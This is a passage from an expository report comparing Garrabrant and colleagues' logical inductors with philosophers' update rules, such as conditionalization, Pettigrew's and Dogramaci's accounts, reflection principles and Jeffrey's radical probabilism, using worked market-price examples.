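A program produces the prices, and arithmetic can describe programs, so the market can include sentences about its own future prices. The current prices of these sentences determine an expected future price. For any quantity X between 0 and 1, the expected value on day n is the average of the prices of n sentences, "X is greater than 0", "X is greater than 1/n", and so on up to "X is greater than (n − 1)/n". For example, let X be the price of some conjecture next week. If the four sentences on day 4 are priced at 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the expected price is 0.5.

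The theorem of no expected net update applies to lists of sentences that an efficient program can write out. For such a list, the difference between the price of the nth sentence on day n and its expected price on some later day tends to 0. Suppose a computation will settle digit number 10ⁿ by the later day, and prices will by then reflect the result. The price of "the digit is a 7" will then be close to 1 or close to 0. If the sentence "the later price will be close to 1" is priced at 0.10 today, the expected later price is about 0.10, so today's price for "the digit is a 7" should also be about 0.10. An inductor's prices therefore do not remain persistently low on sentences whose expected later prices are high. This is similar to the reflection principle that Staffel and De Bona rely on, but it holds only approximately and in the long run.

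The self-trust theorem is, very roughly, that the price of a sentence today, given that its later price will be above some threshold, is at least as high as the threshold. For example, if a conjecture has a price of 0.30 today, and "its price next year will be above 0.95" has a price of 0.20, then "the conjecture is true and its price next year will be above 0.95" should have a price of at least 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19. A high future price counts as good evidence for the conjecture, even though today's price is low. Again, the theorem holds along a list and with an error that shrinks to 0.

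The exact theorem uses a blurred threshold, so a later price counts fully if it is clearly above 0.95 and only partly if it is barely above. With a sharp threshold, the theorem would be false because some sentences refer to their own prices. One example is "the price of this sentence next year will be below 0.50". If next year's price is 0.50 or more, this sentence is certainly false, and today's prices conditional on that should reflect its falsity instead of deferring to next year's price. Conditional only on next year's price being extremely close to 0.50, on either side, today's price is about 0.50.

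## Whether logical inductors follow any of the three rules

Garrabrant and colleagues designed logical inductors to resist exploitation rather than to follow an update rule. They wanted conditional prices to roughly obey Bayes' theorem, and they describe their approach as similar in spirit to Hacking's, although they find his methods unsatisfactory. They do not otherwise compare logical inductors with the philosophers' rules, so the comparisons and invented markets below are this report's own unless credited to someone else.

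### Today's conditional price and tomorrow's price

Suppose that a sentence E joins the list of theorems on day 51. If the market conditionalized on E, the price of any sentence X on day 51 would equal its conditional price given E on day 50. The closure theorem does not guarantee this. It shows that the conditional prices given E form a logical inductor for a list that includes E. The market's ordinary prices form one too, since putting E on the list 50 days early changes only finitely many valuations of the traders' holdings, and two logical inductors for the same list can have different prices on any given day.

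The price of a theorem tends to 1, so the price of X and the conditional price of X given E tend to the same limit. This doesn't restrict the prices on day 51, because a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on a single day.

The price on day 51 depends on the traders' strategies, which can't be inferred from the prices on day 50. Imagine three markets that all price E at 0.40, X at 0.50 and "X and E" at 0.30 on day 50, so the conditional price of X given E is 0.75. When E joins the list, its price goes straight to 1. X and "X and E" now have the same truth value in every plausible world, so traders looking for riskless profits keep the two prices equal. The other traders are equally strong, and each buys or sells in proportion to the gap between the price and its own valuation.

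| How the other traders value the sentences | Price of X on day 51 |
|---|---|
| One values X at 0.50; one values "X and E" at 0.30 | 0.40 |
| One values X at 0.50; one values "X and E" at three quarters of the price of E | 0.63 |
| One values "X and E" at three quarters of the price of E; one values "X and not-E" at a third of the price of not-E | 0.75 |

Only the third market conditionalizes, because all its traders keep their valuations conditional on E fixed. In the first market, the theorem leaves two traders with different valuations of what is now effectively one sentence, and the price settles halfway between those valuations. The price of X falls, although conditionalizing would have raised it.

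Suppose the axioms neither prove nor refute E, and mathematicians adopt it as a new axiom. They could add E to the list of axioms and keep running the market, or keep the old list and use the market's prices conditional on E. Both methods give a logical inductor for the enlarged list, but their prices for a sentence X that is still undecidable can differ permanently, because the closure theorem doesn't make them agree.

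Two inductors for the same list can disagree almost completely about such a sentence X. One can be built by adding to the algorithm an extra trader with $30, which buys X in proportion to how far the price of X is below 0.90. The combined strategy of all the traders never gains more than $1, and the ordinary traders never lose more than $2 in total, so the extra trader can win at most $3. Each share it buys would win at least 10 cents if X were true, and X is true in some plausible world on every day. The trader can therefore never buy more than 30 shares, which cost at most $27, within its $30 budget. If the price stayed well below 0.90, the trader would eventually buy more than that, so the price must settle at 0.90 or higher. The other inductor can be built with a trader that sells X above 0.10, which would hold the price at 0.10 or lower. Both markets are logical inductors because no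 efficient trader can exploit either one.

An inductor can't rely on conditionalization alone. Suppose a program calculated starting prices and then only conditionalized on theorems as they arrived. If the starting prices met the assumptions of Demski's manipulation result, some order of theorems would keep the price of an undecidable sentence swinging forever, and a trader could profit from every swing. The closure theorem avoids this problem because the market recomputes the underlying prices each day before anyone conditions on the list.

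### The theorem prover's worlds

Each new theorem removes some of the worlds used to value traders' holdings, much as a discovery removes some of the possibilities that Hacking's agent has left open. Dogramaci objected that Hacking's and Pettigrew's view lets one excuse almost any credences by crediting a person with more possibilities. This objection does not apply to the market, because the list of theorems determines which worlds remain.

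However, the worlds limit how much traders can stake, not what the prices can be. Personal Probabilism requires credences to be a weighted average of the truth values at the remaining worlds. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate trading with a day on which "1 + 1 = 2" costs 90 cents and "1 + 1 ≠ 2" costs 5 cents. Exactly one of the two is true in every plausible world, so prices that satisfied Personal Probabilism would add up to a dollar. These add up to 95 cents, so a trader who buys both is sure to make 5 cents. A logical inductor can have such prices as long as traders' profits from them stay bounded.

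In the truth-table student's example, Peirce's law is true in every plausible world from the first day, because all of those worlds respect the meanings of "if" and "not". Its price can still start at 0.50 and rise as traders that check truth tables join the market. On Pettigrew's account, the student is uncertain because there are worlds she has not ruled out, whereas the market's uncertainty comes from traders that have not yet detected that the law is true in all the plausible worlds.

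In another respect, inductors are stricter than Personal Probabilism. Suppose that whenever one program reports an error on an input, a second program outputs 0 on that input, but proving this for any particular input takes years. Until the proof arrives, some plausible worlds contain the error without the 0, so Personal Probabilism would let an agent be more confident of the error than of the 0. On a long list of such inputs, an inductor eventually prices the error at most slightly above the 0, even before the proofs arrive. Garrabrant and colleagues criticize Hacking on this point, saying that relaxing the laws of probability until someone proves an implication leaves open what probabilities to assign before the proof.

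When a proof arrives, the market need not drop the worlds it rules out and rescale the rest. Suppose the conjectures p and q are again priced at 0.70 and 0.50, and "p implies q" is then proved. If one trader values p at 0.70 and an equally strong trader values q at 0.50, both prices settle at 0.60. Pettigrew's rule excludes this response when the worlds specify only whether p and q are true.

### A long-run version of reflection

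The weak General Reflection Principle, which Staffel and De Bona use to derive superconditionalization, requires an agent's present credences to be a weighted average of the credences she might come to have. Garrabrant and colleagues similarly note that a Bayesian who knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince her that Miss Scarlet was the murderer already believes it today, and they present their theorem of no expected net update as the counterpart for logical facts.

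The theorem holds only in the limit, and it deals with one sentence at a time, whereas the principle requires the same weights for every claim. The agent in the earlier example has credence 0.3 in X and 0.6 in Y, but will later have credence 0 in both or 1 in both. An inductor could have those prices on any given day. But if an efficient program can list pairs of this kind, and the later prices in each pair are provably equal, then the two expected later prices converge to each other, and so do the two current prices.

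Another difference is what counts as a possible future. One program computes the inductor's prices and another lists the theorems, so next year's price of X is already a mathematical fact, and only one value for it is logically possible. If the principle covered only logically possible futures, it would require today's price to equal next year's. The principle makes sense for an inductor only if the average includes logically impossible futures, which Staffel and De Bona's personally possible worlds allow.

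Staffel and De Bona derive an update rule from reflection by assuming that the agent becomes certain of what she learns. Their derivation doesn't apply to inductors, because an inductor's price for E can be below 1 on the day of the proof. But something close to conditionalization follows from another result of Garrabrant and colleagues, which extends the theorem of no expected net update to bets whose size depends on later prices. In their example, the value today of a bundle of goods, given that the market will later value it at more than 70 cents, is approximately the later value the market expects in those cases.

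Now let the size of the bet be the later price of E, on a day by which an efficient calculation has settled E. That price will be close to 1 or 0. The theorem then says, approximately, that

price of "X and E" = expected value of (later price of X × later price of E).

Dividing both sides by the price of E gives today's conditional price of X on the left and, on the right, the market's expected later price of X in the cases where E turns out to be true. This result holds along efficiently generated lists, provided that the price of E does not approach 0.

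So a logical inductor conditionalizes on average and in the long run. If the conditional price is 0.75, the later price may be 0.90 in half the cases where E is true and 0.60 in the other half, depending on what other information arrives. Conditionalization on E alone would require 0.75 in every case.

A bet shows why the average matters. Suppose the price of X regularly fell to 0.40 after such proofs, as in the first of the three markets. A trader could sell a share of "X and E" for 30 cents and spend the money on three quarters of a share of E. If E is false, nobody owes anything. If E joins the list, the trader collects 75 cents, buys a share of X for 40 cents to cover the share it sold, and keeps 35 cents. The market can take a few such losses, but not an endless pattern of them that an efficient program could recognize.

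### Prices that move without a new theorem

Prices also change on days when no relevant theorem arrives, because new traders join and traders that have made money can stake more. In this respect inductors resemble Dogramaci's and Staffel's reasoners. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that a long row of ones adds up to an even number, which people have to stop and count to check. The theory records prices explicitly for each day to separate what a reasoner already knows from what she could work out with more computation. For much the same reason, Dogramaci separates having support for a credence from using that support.

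Suppose that a market prices the claims in the case of the doctor who misjudged a test result. The prices are 0.01 for "the patient has the disease", 0.0981 for "the test is positive" and 0.0785 for both together, so the conditional price of the disease given a positive test is 0.80. These prices are inconsistent, because the disease is priced below the conjunction that implies it. The first trader to compare them sells the conjunction, buys the disease and makes at least 6.85 cents without risk. If the traders behind the 0.01 are much stronger than those behind the 0.0785, the price of the conjunction falls to about 0.01 and the conditional price to about 0.10. The market has then rightly violated rigidity, because a conditional price has changed without a new theorem.

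Dogramaci's norms leave open whether to raise the credence in q or lower the credence in p when p turns out to imply q, because Dogramaci has no general account of the strength of reasons. The market provides a rough substitute for that strength, namely how much the traders behind each price can stake, which depends partly on their past profits. The prices of p and q met at 0.60 when their traders could stake equal amounts, but they would meet at 0.55 if the trader behind q could stake three times as much. The substitute is rough because a trader's influence on any given day also depends on its arbitrary place in the algorithm's list.

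However, Staffel's and Dogramaci's reasoners base one attitude on others. A trader may use the price of one sentence to decide what to pay for another, but the logical inductor has no rule for basing one price on another. It searches for prices that balance the combined trades. Often several sets of prices would do so, and the order of the search determines which one it finds.

Whether a sequence of prices is a logical inductor depends only on the prices, not on this process. The same prices produced by accident would also be a logical inductor. Dogramaci would say that a person who reached coherent credences through a bizarre train of thought had not reasoned well, but the theory of logical induction has no counterpart to this criticism.

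Staffel's account of transitional attitudes only partly fits logical inductors. An inductor's prices on undecided sentences are provisional, and it defers to its later prices except on certain self-referential sentences. But Staffel observes that people are reluctant to act on conclusions reached partway through their reasoning. An inductor must trade at its provisional prices every day, and its resistance to exploitation depends on doing so.

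### Radical probabilism

Demski gives the fullest published comparison between logical induction and a philosophical theory of updating. The theory is Jeffrey's radical probabilism, which *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* describes as denying both that inquiry has an ideal, unbiased starting point and that learning something for certain is the only good reason to change a credence. In a talk, Demski called radical probabilism "more or less the same insight" as one gets from logical induction.

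Demski's essay *Radical Probabilism* breaks the orthodox view into five assumptions:

- A rational agent has different beliefs at different times.
- At any one time, those beliefs obey the probability axioms.
- Only observations give her reasons to change them.
- She becomes certain of what she observes.
- Her credences conditional on the observation stay the same, which is rigidity.

Jeffrey keeps the first two and drops the rest. Logical inductors relax the second as well, since their prices obey the axioms only approximately.

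Demski answers the worry that dropping rigidity could invite a Dutch book by arguing that the Dutch book argument for conditionalization assumes the bookmaker knows how the agent will update, so it shows only that people who know how they will update should plan to conditionalize (or to use Jeffrey's rule, if they will not become certain of anything). Someone may have no idea what she would think after seeing a convincing proof that P = NP, a conjecture about efficient computation that most experts doubt. Demski calls the change she would then make a fluid update, and says that for such changes "no single update can be condemned as irrational."

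Rationality still constrains the whole sequence of updates. It requires credences to settle down eventually, and Demski shows that conditionalization does not guarantee this. Suppose an agent is certain that a coin lands heads either one third or two thirds of the time, and gives each hypothesis credence 1/2, but the coin is in fact fair. Whenever the numbers of heads and tails are equal, her credences return to 1/2, and the next toss moves them to 2/3 and 1/3. This happens infinitely often, so her credences never settle. An orthodox Bayesian can answer that the agent should have considered the hypothesis that the coin is fair. Demski thinks this answer fails in general, because the real world is too complicated for anyone to include it among her hypotheses.

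A second requirement is that present credences match expected future ones. Demski illustrates this with a roommate who conditionalizes perfectly on everything she sees. You see her opinions keep shifting but can't trace each shift to an observation. You can still expect her present opinion to be an average of her later ones. Jeffrey accepts the same pattern in a person's opinions without assuming hidden observations behind it. An inductor that conditionalizes only on average fits this description well.

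In the essay's debate, an orthodox Bayesian raises the good objection that any formula for updating is predictable, so an agent who uses one should update rigidly after all. Logical induction offers an answer that Jeffrey did not have, which is that a change in credence can be unpredictable even if a known rule produces it. The algorithm is a fixed formula, but nobody can know its output without doing the computation, and the traders who might exploit it have too little time to do so in general.

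A reader of Demski's essay asked why a much larger bookmaker could not simulate the agent and win money from her. Demski agreed that it matters which bookmakers count, and said that logical induction counts only those with efficiently computable strategies. Logical induction therefore protects the agent only against bookmakers with limited computing power. That seems reasonable if her own computing power is limited too, but it is weaker than a guarantee against all bookmakers.

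Another reader argued that an orthodox Bayesian can describe any update as conditionalization by treating the message that prompted it as an event. If a neighbour phones to say that your alarm went off, you can conditionalize on the phone call. Demski accepted this for phone calls but not for logical induction, where the new prices come from a search for balanced trades. To describe that change as conditionalization, you have to work out the new prices first and then choose "evidence" that fits them. Huttegger's theorem represents almost any single change as conditionalization, but it also requires knowing the new credences first.

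A third reader asked what entitles a radical probabilist to trust her future credences. The essay had said that she trusts the results of careful thinking but not of a pill that scrambles her beliefs. Demski conceded that this is an interpretation of the axioms and does not follow from them. The axioms do leave the question of trust open, because two agents can both meet Jeffrey's standards and not trust each other at all. The two markets that settle on the same undecidable sentence, one above 0.90 and the other below 0.10, are an extreme case.

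A related challenge to Jeffrey is that someone who regards probabilities as subjective can't also regard some probability judgments as better than others. *Radical Probabilism Revisited* (2022) argues that he can meet this challenge. Logical induction suggests one way to do so. Prices that an efficient trader can exploit without limit are worse than prices that no efficient trader can exploit in this way, even though many different price sequences meet that standard.

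Logical induction gives Jeffrey's view substantial but limited support. It shows that a computable procedure can violate rigidity, recover from its mistakes and satisfy a version of reflection, but not that conditionalization is a mistake for someone who has a suitable conditional credence and learns nothing else.

### From prices to choices

Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm makes no decisions, including decisions about what to think about. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), by Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer, addresses decisions by agents who face a series of choices without being logically omniscient. At each choice, the agent picks an option and estimates its reward. The agent competes with hypotheses, each of which supplies a recommended option and a predicted reward.

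The theory has two main requirements. The agent must not keep overestimating its rewards on average. It must also keep testing every efficiently computable hypothesis that continues to predict higher rewards than the agent's own estimate, and may dismiss one only if the rewards in those tests fall short of its predictions. Such an agent learns to value a ticket that pays $1 if a remote digit of π is a 7 at about 10 cents, provided that the digits are unpredictable to it.

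This theory is even further from the philosophers' rules, since the agent needs neither a credence in a theorem nor a conditional credence to update. If a hypothesis contains a faster way of computing digits, the agent learns to rely on it because its predictions prove accurate. The theory suits Savage's original question about risking money on a digit of π. It is less helpful to someone who wants to know how a proof bears on a theory she may never bet on. Its requirements also concern the long run.

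### What long-run guarantees say about one proof

*Logical Induction* opens with the example of Yitang Zhang's proof, published in 2014, that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within some fixed distance of each other. Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted by this result to become more confident in the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs differ by exactly 2, and they ask how much more confident one should be.

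Conditionalization fixes the new credence for anyone with the right prior credences. Because the conjecture entails Zhang's result, the new credence in the conjecture is the old one divided by the old credence in the result. For example, someone with a credence of 0.90 in the conjecture and 0.95 in the result should raise the first to about 0.947. The test for logical inductors permits any price on the day of the proof. The algorithm produces a particular price, but it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that most of their guarantees hold only in the limit, with poor bounds on how long they take, and call the algorithm "ultimately impractical."

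One reply is that single updates are the wrong thing to assess. One forecast of 80% doesn't show whether a forecaster is good, and one response to a proof may not show whether an inductor is good. Over many cases, though, an inductor must be accurate. Suppose it prices infinitely many sentences near 0.80 in an efficiently generated list of sentences that the axioms settle. If the proportion of truths among the sentences priced near 0.80 converges, it converges to about 0.80.

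The condition about convergence matters because an observer who judges the market by its record too early could reject a good method. Garrabrant and colleagues construct a list of sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100 and so on. The sentences in a cluster are all true if a certain very remote digit of π is even, and all false otherwise. A price of 0.50 is sensible for each sentence as long as nobody can predict the digit. But the tenth cluster contains a billion sentences, all true or all false, so the market's record could look terrible after a billion days of sensible prices.

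A better reply is that the objection also applies to the philosophers' rules when an agent lacks the credences they need. For example, Pettigrew's rule often leaves an agent's new credences open when she has no credences in combinations of her sentences. Similarly, a mathematician who had never considered whether Zhang's result was true lacks the credence of 0.95 that conditionalization would divide by, so conditionalization does not determine her new credences either.

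This reply narrows the difference between the theories but doesn't remove it. If an agent has the relevant conditional credence, we can use conditionalization to show that a particular response is wrong on the day she makes it. We can use the theory of logical induction only to show that a pattern of responses is wrong, and the theory sets no date by which the pattern must stop. Someone who has to decide this week whether to spend a year on the twin prime conjecture could use the theory of logical induction to criticize her general method of forming opinions, but not to work out her new credence.
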